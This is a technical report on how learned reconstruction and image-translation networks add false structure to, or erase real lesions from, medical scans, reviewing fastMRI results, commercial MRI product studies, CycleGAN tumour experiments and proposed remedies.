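# Detecting fabricated structure from generative models in clinical imaging pipelines

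## What a scanner measures and what a learned model fills in

MRI and CT scanners record indirect signals, and software computes an image from them. Manufacturers now build neural networks into that software because a network can produce a complete-looking image from a shorter MRI scan or a CT scan with less radiation. The network learns what anatomy usually looks like from many earlier scans, and it sometimes puts typical anatomy where the patient has something else. Imaging researchers call realistic-looking image content that does not match the patient a hallucination.

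Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, show a clear case of fabricated structure in abdominal CT. All four authors work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears imaging software for sale, but they do not write on its behalf. They cut the resolution of a CT image by a factor of four and had a network called SRGAN restore it. The original image, used as the reference, contains one continuous loop of bowel, while SRGAN's version contains two, as well as a plaque-like spot that the reference lacks. A radiologist can recognise the artifacts around an implant without a reference, but the second loop of bowel became apparent only on a thorough comparison with the reference. In another image, SRGAN turned fat into air, and radiologists train to look for even small amounts of air where none belongs.

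In ordinary use there is no reference scan, since the point of the software is to avoid having to make one.

### The part of the image that the scanner does not measure

A forward model is the mathematical description of how the scanner turns the object into measurements. In the linear case it is y = Ax + e, where x is the true image as a list of pixel values, y is the list of measurements, e is noise, and A is the operation the scanner performs.

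An MRI measurement is mostly a Fourier transform. The scanner samples the spatial frequencies of the image on a grid called k-space, and an inverse transform of the full grid recovers the image. Sampling takes time, so a faster scan skips part of the grid. At an acceleration factor of 4, the scanner collects a quarter of the data. *A Tutorial on MRI Reconstruction* (Çukur, Dar and colleagues, 2025) puts routine clinical acceleration at 2 to 4 and a standard brain exam at 20 to 30 minutes, and suggests that advanced reconstruction could shorten the exam to 5 or 10 minutes. Acceleration loses less information than the factor implies, because modern scanners record with several coils at once and the differences between coils replace some of the missing samples.

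In CT, A adds up how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along each ray. *Sparse-View CT Joint Reconstruction Strategy with Sparse Sampling Encoding Layer* describes two ways to lower the dose. One is to use a weaker beam, which makes e larger. The other is to measure from fewer angles, which makes y shorter and causes conventional reconstruction to fill the image with streaks.

Suppose an image has two pixels and a scanner measures only their sum, which is 10. If healthy tissue has equal pixel values, the image could be (5, 5), a healthy patient, or (9, 1), a patient with a bright lesion in the first pixel. The two images differ by (4, −4), which sums to 0, so adding or removing this lesion doesn't change the reading. The null space of the measurement operator A is the set of all changes that leave the reading the same, which here means every multiple of (1, −1).

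The software has to return two values, although the scanner measured only their sum, 10. A model trained only on healthy patients returns (5, 5), which erases the lesion of anyone who has one. If the training data included only patients with lesions, the model returns (9, 1) and gives healthy patients a lesion. Both answers reproduce the measurement exactly, so checking them against the raw data cannot show which is right. A better network would not help either, because the sum does not contain the information needed to choose between them.

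*On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues, 2020) splits every image this way, into a measurement component that the data determine and a null component that they do not. For the patient with the lesion, these are (5, 5) and (4, −4). The paper's simulated MRI scan had 320 × 320 pixels, a single coil and an acceleration factor of 3, so there were roughly 68,000 independent ways to change the image without changing a noiseless measurement.

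A scanner can also measure a detail too weakly to recover it from the noise. Suppose the toy example had a second detector that records one hundredth of the difference between the two pixels. Without noise, this would distinguish the healthy patient, who gives a reading of 0, from the other patient, who gives 0.08. But if noise can shift the reading by 0.1 in either direction, the detector is no use, because recovering the difference means multiplying the reading by 100, which turns noise of 0.1 into an error of 10. Bhadra and colleagues therefore include such barely measured directions in a "generalized" null space. Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) proved a matching result in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*. If a method's output always agrees with the measurements to within the noise, any false detail that it transfers into an image changes the noiseless measurements by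 at most twice the noise level. The lesion is within that limit, since it changes the reading by 0.08 and the limit here is 0.2.

What settles the choice between candidate images is the prior, meaning whatever the method assumes about likely images. Çukur and colleagues write reconstruction as a search for the image x that minimises

‖y − Ax‖² + λΨ(x)

The first term is the mismatch with the data. Ψ is a penalty on unlikely images, and λ sets its weight. In older methods, engineers write Ψ by hand, for instance as a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. With that penalty, the result is (5, 5) for every patient in the two-pixel world, so even a method without a neural network can lose a lesion. Learned methods derive Ψ from training scans. They capture far more of what real anatomy looks like, but nobody can read their assumptions directly from a formula.

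### Four kinds of network

A U-Net takes a rough image, usually made by a quick inverse transform of the incomplete data, and outputs a cleaned version in a single pass. It is named for its U shape. It shrinks the image through coarser and coarser scales, then builds it up again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. Developers often train it to minimise average squared error. If one training patient in ten has the lesion, the output that minimises this error is (5.4, 4.6), a faint smear that matches no patient. The single pass also does not force the output to agree with y.

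An unrolled network adds that constraint by alternating, for a fixed number of rounds, between a network step that improves the image and a data-consistency step that pulls it back towards the measurements. Suppose the scanner measured a sum of 10 for two pixels, and the network step proposes (8, 4), which adds up to 12. A full correction subtracts 1 from each pixel to give (7, 3). This fixes the sum but leaves the difference of 4 as the network proposed it. *Enhanced muscle MRI using deep learning* describes a Siemens reconstruction of this type, which its developers trained on 25,000 fully sampled slices from healthy volunteers. Its prior for whatever the scanner didn't measure well therefore comes from people without disease. This doesn't prove that the product erases lesions, since the data-consistency steps protect what the scanner did measure well.

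A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs a generator, which makes images, with a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real scans. The generator is trained to make images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real scans. SRGAN is a GAN whose training also includes a squared-error comparison with the correct image. But its discriminator's score depends only on whether a patch resembles real CT in general, so an invented second loop of bowel can score well if it looks realistic.

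A diffusion model learns to remove noise added to training images. To produce a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. In reconstruction, a data-consistency correction follows each step. Because the starting noise is random, two runs on the same measurement can differ. If one in ten training patients has a lesion, an ideal diffusion model would return (5, 5) in nine runs out of ten and (9, 1) in the other. Each output looks like a real patient, unlike the U-Net's smear, and a radiologist who receives only one of them cannot tell that the other was possible.

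### When the patient differs from the training scans

A model learns its prior from other patients' scans. Distribution shift is a difference between those training scans and the scans the model is used on, such as a different scanner, age group or disease. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2026) describes resulting failures that match the two-pixel models. A model may add a lesion to a healthy liver if liver lesions are too common in its training set, or fail on a rare disease if it was trained mostly on healthy patients.

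Bhadra and colleagues trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images and tested it on 69 images from adults and 69 from children. For the adults, it made smaller null-space errors than two methods that use no training scans, but this advantage disappeared for the children. *Investigating medical imaging hallucinations* (Shelton, 2022) describes one of the failures, a realistic but false fold that the network added to a child's brain image. The children's scans also came from different MRI machines, so age may not be the only cause.

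Kc and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison by holding the patient fixed. They trained SRGAN on CT images reconstructed with a smooth filter, then tested it on 188 smooth-filter and 188 sharp-filter images of one patient. Their sFRC method, which compares small patches of the output with the reference scan, flagged 451 of 12,032 patches (3.7%) for the smooth filter and 787 (6.5%) for the sharp one. Sharp images are a little harder to restore even without a trained model, since the rate for ordinary interpolation rose from 36.8% to 39.0%, but SRGAN's rate rose by about three quarters. One patient is weak evidence for the exact rates, but the two test sets differed only in the reconstruction filter, which is a software setting.

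A shift of this kind can degrade a reconstruction in ways that the output image alone does not always reveal, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology*.

### From raw data to the reader

Networks can enter a clinical pipeline at several points, and the point of entry limits what anyone can check them against.

Reconstruction comes first, and networks at this stage can use the raw data, though not all do so to the same degree. *Recent trends in scientific research in chest radiology* classes Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost and Philips's SmartSpeed AI as physics-driven, and Canon's AiCE and GE's AIR Recon DL as post-processing, although all four are sold as "deep learning reconstruction". According to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images*, GE's TrueFidelity became the first commercial deep learning reconstruction product for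 CT in 2019. The review adds that developers often freeze such networks before release so that they stop learning.

The next stage is enhancement, in which software denoises or sharpens a finished image. (Kc and colleagues use "restoration" for reconstruction and enhancement together.) SwiftMR, the FDA-cleared product in *Examining the Effect of Deep Learning-Based Image Reconstruction*, works on DICOM files, the standard format for hospital images, so it accepts scans from any manufacturer's machine. But an ordinary DICOM image does not include the k-space data, so a data-consistency step could only compare the output with the finished image.

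Modality synthesis goes further and generates one kind of scan from another, such as a PET scan from an MRI scan. PET shows how tissue functions, while MRI mainly shows its structure. Xia and colleagues point out that function can change before structure does, or without any detectable change in structure. In such cases, the MRI data may hold no trace of the abnormality, so the generated PET scan would either miss it or show one that came entirely from the prior.

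The reconstructed image then goes to a radiologist, or to other software that outlines organs, extracts numerical features or classifies disease. Çukur and colleagues call reconstruction the foundational step for these programs. If the image shows two loops of bowel, a segmentation program will probably outline both, whether or not both are real.

### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *CHEM* (2025), a paper on deep learning in image processing, reports that there is no consensus on how to detect or quantify hallucinations, and Iagaru and colleagues call hallucination "a fuzzy concept".

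Definitions of "hallucination" differ most over omissions. The position paper by Xia and colleagues, also called the DREAM report, restricts the term to plausible-looking abnormalities or artifacts that AI has fabricated. It uses "illusion" for a real lesion that the model replaces with normal tissue, and for a uniform error in brightness. Kc and colleagues count both additions and removals as hallucinations. They also include over-smoothing among the errors that their method detects, whereas *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) excludes blurring and missing texture on the grounds that they lower quality without adding meaningful content.

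Bhadra and colleagues define a hallucination as false structure that comes from the prior, whether a network learned that prior or an engineer wrote it. False structure from scanner error does not count. Their formula counts a null-space error only at pixels where the method's own null component is not zero, a rule they chose so that a plain inverse with no prior would score no hallucinations. In the two-pixel models, the formula counts the invented lesion in full, as (4, −4), but misses the erased lesion because (5, 5) has a null component of zero. Exact zeros are rare in real images, so in practice the formula catches many removals, and their maps did pick up fine structure that the hand-written prior had smoothed away.

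The choice of definition can decide which model looks safe. If 10 of 100 patients in the two-pixel world have the lesion, the model that returns (5, 5) for everyone has a hallucination rate of zero by the DREAM definition. The rate is 10% if removals also count, because the model removes all 10 lesions. A developer who reported only the first rate would be reporting accurately but would hide the fact that the model is useless.

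In this report, "hallucination" covers both additive errors, where the model invents structure, and subtractive errors, where it removes structure that the patient has. Published rates do not follow this convention. The 6.5% that Kc and colleagues report for SRGAN is a share of image patches, and it counts merged structures and lost detail as well as invented plaques. It cannot be converted to or from a rate of invented lesions per patient, which measures something different.

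## What learned reconstruction has added to scans or removed from them

The cleanest way to catch a false structure is to delete part of a complete scan's raw data, have the network fill the gap, and compare the result with the image from the full data. Both images come from the same scan, so any difference comes from the deleted data and the method that replaced them. But this only simulates a shorter scan. When the scan really was shorter, getting a reference image means scanning the patient again. The patient may have moved between scans, and the scanner settings usually differ, so a mismatch isn't always caused by the network.

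### The fastMRI challenges

fastMRI is a large public collection of raw MRI data. The researchers behind it, mainly from New York University and Facebook, have run open contests in reconstructing images from part of the data. The 2019 contest used knee scans, and its organisers asked radiologists to rank the entries by overall image quality, as they explain in *Advancing machine learning for MR image reconstruction with an open competition* (2020). Many entries were good at an acceleration factor of 4. At a factor of 8, all of them began to miss pathology, according to Muckley, Riemenschneider and colleagues (2020), in *Results of the 2020 fastMRI Challenge for Machine Learning MR Image Reconstruction*.

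For the 2020 contest, Muckley and colleagues switched to brain scans and asked radiologists to judge how well each image showed the pathology. Eight groups submitted 19 entries, which they had to train on scans from Siemens machines. The organisers held back 894 complete scans for the evaluation, 329 of them from GE and Philips machines. They simulated 4x and 8x acceleration and used the GE and Philips scans for a separate "Transfer" track at 4x. They chose three finalists in each track by SSIM, an automatic score that measures local similarity to the reference and equals 1 for identical images. Six radiologists then compared the finalists' images of six cases per track with the complete scans, without knowing which team had made each image.

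False structure appeared in all three tracks. At 4x, team Neurospin's network drew a blood vessel that the reference lacks, possibly because surgical staples had distorted the signal nearby. At 8x, team ATB's network drew a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid, and it blurred the edges of a mass in the same image. Both networks were unrolled and included data-consistency steps, which did not prevent the false structures. In the Transfer track, team ResoNNance's network added what looked like a sulcus (a groove in the brain's surface) or a large vessel. Some networks also replaced an abnormality with a normal-looking sulcus or vessel, which leaves a reader with no visible sign that anything is wrong.

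The radiologists' rankings only partly reflect these errors. The team AIRS Medical won every track, with an average rank between 1.11 and 1.36 out of 3. Neurospin came second at 4x with 1.94, despite its false vessel. At 8x, ATB came third with 2.28, just behind Neurospin's 2.25. ResoNNance came last in the Transfer track with 2.78, and the radiologists scored its artifacts at 3.08 on a four-point scale where 3 means diagnostic quality suffers. Each figure is an average over six cases, which limits the effect of one false vessel. Ranks also only compare the teams with each other, and several radiologists said they would accept none of the images at 8x or in the Transfer track, including the winner's.

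The radiologists' favourite had the highest SSIM of the three finalists in 16 of 18 cases. But the images with the invented vessel, cleft and sulcus also scored high, so a high SSIM did not rule out false structure. SSIM averages over a whole slice, and a thin false vessel covers very little of it.

Muckley and colleagues did not count hallucinations and knew of no automatic method for doing so. According to the review *Deep Learning for Accelerated and Robust MRI Reconstruction* (2024), the organisers found hallucinations in "many" of the top-performing models. The published examples come from three of the five finalist teams, but they are a handful of selected images, so they can't provide a rate. Muckley and colleagues also recommend confirming their results before clinical use on scans that were actually accelerated. An MRI signal fades while the scanner records it, and deleting data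 afterwards does not reproduce how a shorter scan would sample that fading signal.

### Deep Resolve Boost on accelerated brain scans

*Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology* (Hakim, Rohner and colleagues, 2026) compared standard scans with accelerated scans that used Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial product from Siemens. According to the results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, and it equalled or exceeded that of the standard scan in 95.7% of sequences (sets of images that share one type of contrast). However, 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained newly introduced artifacts, and artifacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.

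A sequence can have a new artifact and still get a high quality rating, because the rating covers a whole set of images and low noise does much to raise it. A single new artifact anywhere in the sequence is enough to count towards the 84.8%. If both percentages refer to the same sequences, at least 80.5% of them (84.8 + 95.7 − 100) had a new artifact and were still rated at least as good as the standard scan. A high quality rating is therefore almost no evidence that an image is free of new artifacts.

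In two patients, the accelerated images had less noise and slightly better overall quality than the standard ones, but they also showed new signal changes in or just beneath the cortex of the temporal lobes that a reader could mistake for disease. Hakim and colleagues checked the same regions on other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D images, and found no lesions there. A real lesion can be invisible on one type of MRI contrast, so the absence of a lesion on several sequences, one of them at higher resolution, is much stronger evidence than its absence on one. This check is weaker if a hospital accelerates every sequence with the same network, because the errors may not be independent.

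The false signals in these two patients are hallucinations, but the 84.8% is not a hallucination rate, because "artifact" also covers stripes, ghost images and other flaws that no radiologist would mistake for anatomy. The quoted figures do not separate these flaws from false lesions. Iagaru and colleagues cite the study as evidence that hallucinations in MRI "are not rare events", a stronger claim than the figure supports. Hakim and colleagues also found that the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were less clear in the accelerated images. This loss of detail can hide a lesion, but it is a subtractive error only if something real has disappeared.

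The accelerated and standard images come from separate acquisitions, so some of the differences may be due to motion or the faster scan itself rather than to learned reconstruction. *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use* (Haller, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI-accelerated scan of a patient's lower spine that showed uneven signal inside the spinal canal, which could have been a tumour. A standard scan several days later looked normal. Haller and colleagues suspect the timing of the faster sequence, which can change how flowing spinal fluid appears. If they are right, the same false tumour might have appeared without any network. Also reconstructing the accelerated raw data with a conventional method would help to settle such cases.

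Siemens Healthineers partly explains how its Deep Resolve Boost software behaves. The company trained the software to remove noise and also forces its output to agree with the raw data. As a result, the software tends to smooth regions that would be very noisy in a conventional image, and Siemens warns that this smooth look can mislead radiologists. Grain in a conventional scan shows them where the image is unreliable, and smoothing removes that grain. The smoothing may be relevant to the artifacts that Hakim and colleagues found, which commonly affected the brainstem and deep grey matter. Both regions lie far from the coils around the head, and accelerated scans tend to be noisiest at that distance.

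*Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI*, a report from the University of Bern, describes a false finding from the same product in an MRI arthrogram, a scan taken after contrast agent is injected into a joint. The reconstruction inserted a cartilage delamination, meaning that a layer of cartilage appeared to have come loose. This error is additive in the strict sense, and the added structure corresponds to a specific diagnosis.

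### Lesions that faded or disappeared

Removals are harder to notice than additions because a reader has no reason to question a normal-looking region. The clearest clinical example in Haller and colleagues' review is a patient with probable micrometastases (tiny secondary tumours) in the brain. They were visible on a standard scan but seemed to have gone on a follow-up scan with a commercial AI acceleration tool. A doctor might have taken this for a response to treatment, but a third scan, again a standard one, still showed them. Haller and colleagues ruled out small differences in slice position or head orientation as the explanation. However, this is one patient, and the dose of contrast agent and the length of the scan also affect how many small lesions are visible.

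In another patient, a commercial tool cut the time for a brain sequence from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds. Several small white-matter lesions became fainter but did not vanish. A single missed lesion can change the treatment of someone with multiple sclerosis.

Papers more often show example images of these errors than count them. Haller and colleagues summarise one study of 33 patients with 94 brain metastases, in which readers missed five on the accelerated images. They also give the sensitivity as 92%, which would mean seven or eight misses, so the exact count is uncertain. Readers were more likely to miss metastases that were smaller than 4 mm and took up little contrast agent. Unusually, the protocol also lowered the resolution in a direction where this saves no time, so some of the misses may come from a badly designed scan rather than from the reconstruction.

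Radmanesh, Muckley and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Acceleration Limits of Deep Learning Variational Network–based Two-dimensional Brain MRI*, trained a network on 5,847 brain images and tested it on simulated scans accelerated by up to 100x. Haller and colleagues reprint some of the results. Even large, aggressive tumours can disappear near the top of that range, but such losses occur mostly above 24x. In the 2019 knee contest, by contrast, every entry began to miss pathology at 8x. Lesion size probably explains much of the difference. Large structures depend mainly on the centre of k-space, which accelerated scans usually record in full, while small or thin ones depend on the outer samples that the scanner skips. A hospital therefore can't assume that an acceleration factor that is safe for large tumours is also safe for small metastases.

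Enhancing a finished image can add false structures and remove real ones in the same picture. Haller and colleagues applied an experimental, non-commercial super-resolution network to a brain scan from a 1-tesla machine. The network added a false lesion in the left frontal lobe, enlarged one of the fluid-filled spaces that surround blood vessels, and erased a smaller one beside it. The contrast between grey and white matter improved noticeably, and Haller and colleagues point out that the usual noise measurements, which average over a large region, may improve too.

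### False findings in PET and SPECT

PET and SPECT scanners count radioactive decays from a tracer in the patient's body. A lower dose or a shorter scan gives fewer counts, which makes random variation larger relative to the signal. A region that averages 100 counts varies by about 10, or 10%, from scan to scan. At a tenth of the dose, it averages 10 counts and varies by about 3, or 32%. A small lesion and a chance cluster of counts can then look alike. Whether a denoising network treats a spot as a lesion or as noise depends largely on what it learned in training.

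Xia and colleagues show examples of a PET denoising network that generated false lesions and a SPECT network that produced a false positive on a perfusion scan, which shows how well blood reaches the tissue. Readers of perfusion scans look for areas with too little tracer, so a false positive would suggest poor blood supply where the supply is normal.

Networks can also replace attenuation correction, which compensates for the radiation that the body absorbs before it can reach the detector. This step normally requires a CT scan. Xia and colleagues show a network that worked without the CT and created a false abnormality in a PET image of the brain. They also show a SPECT network that overestimated the tracer, which led to a false-negative perfusion result. In perfusion imaging the abnormality is a lack of signal, so a network can hide disease by adding signal. The DREAM definition of hallucination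 excludes the omission of real lesions, but the DREAM report lists this case as a hallucination.

Xia and colleagues selected all of these images from earlier papers as illustrations and gave no counts. They add that networks in nuclear medicine rarely invent whole organs or other major structures, and that the typical error is a small, believable abnormality. The second loop of bowel that SRGAN produced in CT was much larger than that.

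### Which change came before the error

The table sorts the main MRI and CT cases by what differed from the training data or from the standard scan.

| Change | Error | Short or degraded scan | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | Pathology missing from knee images at 8x (Muckley and colleagues) | Simulated | All entries in the 8x track |
| Acceleration | False fluid cleft at 8x (Muckley and colleagues) | Simulated | One selected image |
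| Acceleration | Vanished micrometastases (Haller and colleagues) | Real | One patient |
| Acceleration | New artifacts with Deep Resolve Boost, some resembling lesions (Hakim and colleagues) | Real | 84.8% of sequences for all artifacts; two patients for false lesions |
| Scanner maker | False sulcus or vessel (Muckley and colleagues) | Simulated | One selected image |
| Disease or surgery | False vessel, possibly due to staples (Muckley and colleagues) | Simulated | One selected image |
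| Age | False fold in a child's brain (Bhadra and colleagues; Shelton) | Simulated | One selected image |
| Reconstruction kernel (the CT filter) | More suspect patches with a sharp filter (Kc and colleagues) | Simulated | 376 images of one patient |

Acceleration differs from the other problems because it reduces the measured data that constrain the image. The fastMRI teams knew they would face 8x scans and could train for them, so their errors at 8x can be explained without a mismatch with the training data. More varied training scans can help with an unfamiliar scanner or age group, but they cannot replace measurements that the scanner never took.

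Differences between scanner makers can also have mundane causes. Most networks in the Transfer track did worse on GE scans than on Philips scans, although all had trained on Siemens data. GE's machines had automatically discarded some extra samples that Siemens and Philips keep in their raw files. Muckley and colleagues had seen this alone lower SSIM by 0.1 to 0.4 in networks not adjusted for it. The GE scans also used a different version of one common brain sequence. A hospital that tests a network on another manufacturer's scanner may mostly be testing whether the software reads the file correctly, and a software update could cause the same problem on a scanner that had passed.

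### Product studies that report no false structure

Most published studies of commercial MRI products are favourable. Haller and colleagues asked vendors for peer-reviewed work on their tools and received 93 studies with 12,177 patients in total. Vendors have little reason to pass on studies that make their products look bad. Readers rated image quality in 94% of the studies, and 90% measured noise or contrast over large regions. Only 29% clearly included a dedicated analysis of small lesions, and the share was 22% for tools that scanner manufacturers sell with their own machines.

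*Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* is a fairly typical example. It compares 113 pairs of sequences from 26 patients, who each had both conventional scans and scans with Siemens's Deep Resolve. Four neuroradiologists rated the image quality without knowing which method had been used. Blinding keeps the ratings fair, but a convincing false lesion would not necessarily lower them, as Hakim and colleagues' results show. The sample is also small. Even if the readers had searched for false lesions and found none, the true rate could still be as high as 11% of patients, because at that rate a group of 26 would contain no case about 5% of the time.

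*Optimizing high-resolution knee MRI at 3 tesla* (Deppe, Lerchbaumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 standard knee examinations with 75 that used deep learning. Three blinded readers scored overall quality, anatomical delineation, fat saturation, motion artefacts and artefacts from foreign bodies. None of these scores measured whether a structure in the image was real.

Some studies checked specific lesions. In *Optimizing Image Quality with High-Resolution, Deep-Learning-Based Diffusion-Weighted Imaging in Breast Cancer Patients*, every lesion was visible both with and without deep learning, and the scan was 22% shorter. This is evidence against the removal of lesions, but only large ones, since their average size was 25 mm. *Deep-Learning-Based Reconstruction of Single-Breath-Hold 3 mm HASTE Improves Abdominal Image Quality* reports occasional tiny zebra stripes in abdominal scans. The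 stripes, which are artifacts but not hallucinations, did not affect diagnosis.

The choice of comparison image can also limit what a study can find. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025), in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases*, compared two learned reconstructions in 47 patients. If both networks make the same mistake, comparing them will not expose it. *Deep learning-based Intraoperative MRI reconstruction* (2025) describes a network trained on fastMRI data and tested on scans that were actually accelerated, taken from 40 patients during brain tumour surgery. The study compared the network with compressed sensing, an older method that fills in missing data with a hand-written prior, so either image could be wrong when the two disagree.

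Haller and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are probably rare at the usual acceleration factors of 2 to 4, and that nobody has reported any with commercial tools under recommended protocols. One of these researchers holds stock or options in Subtle Medical, which sells image-enhancement software. The first claim is plausible, since lower acceleration leaves less for the network to fill in. The second is hard to reconcile with the false delamination in *Deep Learning Reconstruction of Accelerated MRI* and the false temporal-lobe signals that Hakim and colleagues found, unless those scans departed from the recommended settings. Haller and colleagues also call hallucinations "poorly investigated", and because so few studies have looked for small lesions, the lack of reports is weak evidence that the errors are rare.

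## What goes wrong when one kind of scan is generated from another

An accelerated MRI scan measures part of the image to be reconstructed, but a network that generates a CT image from an MRI scan has no CT measurements. In the notation y = Ax + e, there is no y for the CT image x, so a data-consistency step cannot correct the output and nobody can check it against raw CT data. The MRI scan is the only information about the patient, and it constrains the CT image only where both scans respond to the same tissue properties. For example, dense bone and air both look almost black on ordinary MRI but lie near opposite ends of the CT scale, so the network has to distinguish them by their position and surroundings.

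In *Hallucinations in medical devices*, Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the FDA (2025) write that translating one kind of scan into another can work only if the training data determine one correct output for each input. No such unique mapping exists when the physics of the two scans differs vastly, as with PET and CT. The researchers write that hallucinations "must be expected" in that case and advise against using generative models, though the developers of UP-GAN, an uncertainty-predicting network, chose PET-to-CT translation as a test. Hallucinations must also be expected when the patient has a disease that was absent from the training scans.

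No training loss can supply the missing information, and some losses can also reward a network for removing a tumour that the input shows clearly.

### How a training loss can reward a false tumour

Suppose a developer wants to turn FLAIR images into T1 images, which are two types of MRI contrast. In a GAN, the generator f translates a FLAIR image a into an image f(a), and the discriminator D scores any image between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be a real T1 scan. Training adjusts D to maximise

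E[log D(b)] + E[log(1 − D(f(a)))]

where b is a real T1 image and E is the average over the training set. It adjusts f to minimise

E[−log D(f(a))]

Neither formula compares f(a) with the same patient's T1 image. The generator's outputs only have to resemble real T1 images as a group, which is why researchers call this distribution matching.

Suppose that 50% of the FLAIR images show a tumour but only 10% of the T1 images do. A faithful generator would draw a tumour in half of its outputs. In a batch of 100 real and 100 generated images, 10 real and 50 generated ones would then contain a tumour, so a discriminator that looks only for tumours should give an image with a tumour a score of 10/60, or 0.17, and an image without one 90/140, or 0.64. The generator's loss is 1.79 with a tumour and 0.44 without, so erasing a tumour lowers the loss by 1.35. This reward disappears only when 10% of the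 outputs contain tumours, and by then the network has erased the tumours of 40 of the 50 patients who have one. If the shares are reversed, the loss rewards the network for adding tumours to 40 of 90 healthy patients.

Equal shares of tumour scans in the two training sets remove this pressure, but they do not guarantee a correct translation. A network could erase every tumour, add the same number of tumours to healthy patients' scans, and still match the distribution.

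CycleGAN, a widely used model that can train on scans from unrelated patients, adds a second network g that translates the output back. Its cycle-consistency loss penalises the difference between the result and the original image:

|g(f(a)) − a|

The penalty rises when g cannot restore a tumour that f has erased, but f can keep the penalty low by encoding the tumour in faint pixel patterns that g learns to decode. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), a review of cancer imaging, describes CycleGAN hiding features of the source image in this way. A low cycle error therefore shows that the information survives in the generated image, but the visible anatomy can still be wrong.

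Developers who have both scans of each patient can use stronger losses. A conditional GAN also gives the discriminator the source image, so it can detect when a tumour in the FLAIR image is missing from the generated T1 image. An L1 loss uses no discriminator and penalises the average absolute difference, |f(a) − b|, between the generated image f(a) and the patient's real T1 image b.

### The experiment that varied the share of tumours

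Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, compared a CycleGAN, a conditional GAN and an L1 model on this FLAIR-to-T1 task. They used 1,700 image slices from a synthetic dataset made by adding tumours to healthy brains. Half the slices showed a tumour, and every FLAIR slice had a matching T1 slice. They set aside 300 slices for testing, 53% of them with tumours, and built training sets from the rest.

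They trained each type of model at 11 tumour shares from 0% to 100%, for 33 models in total. For CycleGAN, they varied the share only in the T1 images and kept the FLAIR images at 50%. The other two models need matched pairs, so the share changed in both sets together. A separate network then classified each translated image as healthy or tumour. It was right about 80% of the time on the test set.

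CycleGAN changed the diagnosis most. When none of its T1 training images contained tumours, it removed tumours from the scans of patients who had them. It drew tumours in healthy brains, some of them hard to spot, when all of those training images contained tumours. In between, the classifier labelled more of its outputs as tumours as the share of T1 training images with tumours rose. Classifications of the conditional GAN's outputs were more stable, but its pixel error varied with the tumour share, and the tumours in its outputs also grew larger as that share rose.

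The L1 model was the most consistent. It failed clearly only when it was trained on images without tumours and then used to translate an image with one. A model trained only on tumour slices could still translate healthy brains, probably because those slices also contain healthy tissue.

The classifier also missed some errors. For some patients, it labelled all 33 translations correctly even though the tumour faded in some images and grew in others. Doctors often judge whether a treatment is working by the tumour's size, so a correctly labelled image could still mislead them.

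The classifier is wrong for one image in five, so the individual percentages are rough, but a constant error rate would not make the tumour count rise with the share of tumours in the training data. The comparison between models is less fair, because only CycleGAN was trained on two sets with different tumour shares. The experiment therefore cannot show how much worse CycleGAN would be than the other models if the shares matched. Cohen and colleagues call their main example a caricature, but a developer who collects MRI scans from one clinic and CT scans from another will rarely get equal shares of every disease, and cannot balance a disease that nobody has labelled. Cohen and colleagues recommended that doctors not interpret translated images directly, but did not object to using them as extra training data for other software.

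### Paired training, lesion losses and diffusion models

Paired training is now the norm for generating CT images. *Generating synthetic computed tomography for radiotherapy* (Rogowski, Terpstra and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the SynthRAD2025 contest, in which all 25 ranked entries trained on matched scans. Some of the best entries were GANs, but they combined the discriminator with direct comparisons to the real CT image. Diffusion and related flow-matching models generally did worse than the other types, although each of the contest's two tasks had only three such entries.

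Even with paired scans, training does little to preserve small lesions when the loss is averaged over the whole image, because a lesion that fills 0.5% of the pixels barely affects that average. *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* suggests adding a separate loss inside areas that experts have marked. *Lesion-Aware Post-Training of Latent Diffusion Models for Synthesizing Diffusion MRI* (2025) applies a similar idea to stroke. Latent diffusion models work on a compressed version of the image, so the method adds a further round of training that compares lesions in the full-size image. On data from 817 patients, it outlined lesions more accurately than existing translation models. The input was CT perfusion, which tracks blood flow through the brain, so it contained direct evidence of the stroke.

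A lesion loss requires training images that contain the lesion. In *Tackling Structural Hallucination in Image Translation with Local Diffusion*, Kim, Jin and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model only on healthy brain images, then used it to translate between T1 and FLAIR images of patients with tumours. The model turned tumour tissue into healthy-looking white matter. It had no discriminator, so distribution matching between unpaired sets cannot explain the error, which resembles the failure of the L1 model trained without tumour images.

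Kim and colleagues' remedy, local diffusion, requires no retraining. An anomaly detector first marks the parts of the input that look unlike the training images. The diffusion model then generates the marked and unmarked regions separately, which keeps the healthy surroundings from influencing the tumour. It processes the regions together only in the last steps, to remove the visible seam, because Kim and colleagues found that most hallucinations form in the early and middle steps.

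The test compared the true tumour outline with the one a segmentation program drew on each generated image. The Dice coefficient, which is 0 for no overlap and 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.194 to 0.590. SSIM, the similarity score used in the fastMRI contests, changed little when the tumours returned, rising only from 0.709 to 0.720. Dice reached 0.670 when hand-drawn outlines replaced the anomaly detector.

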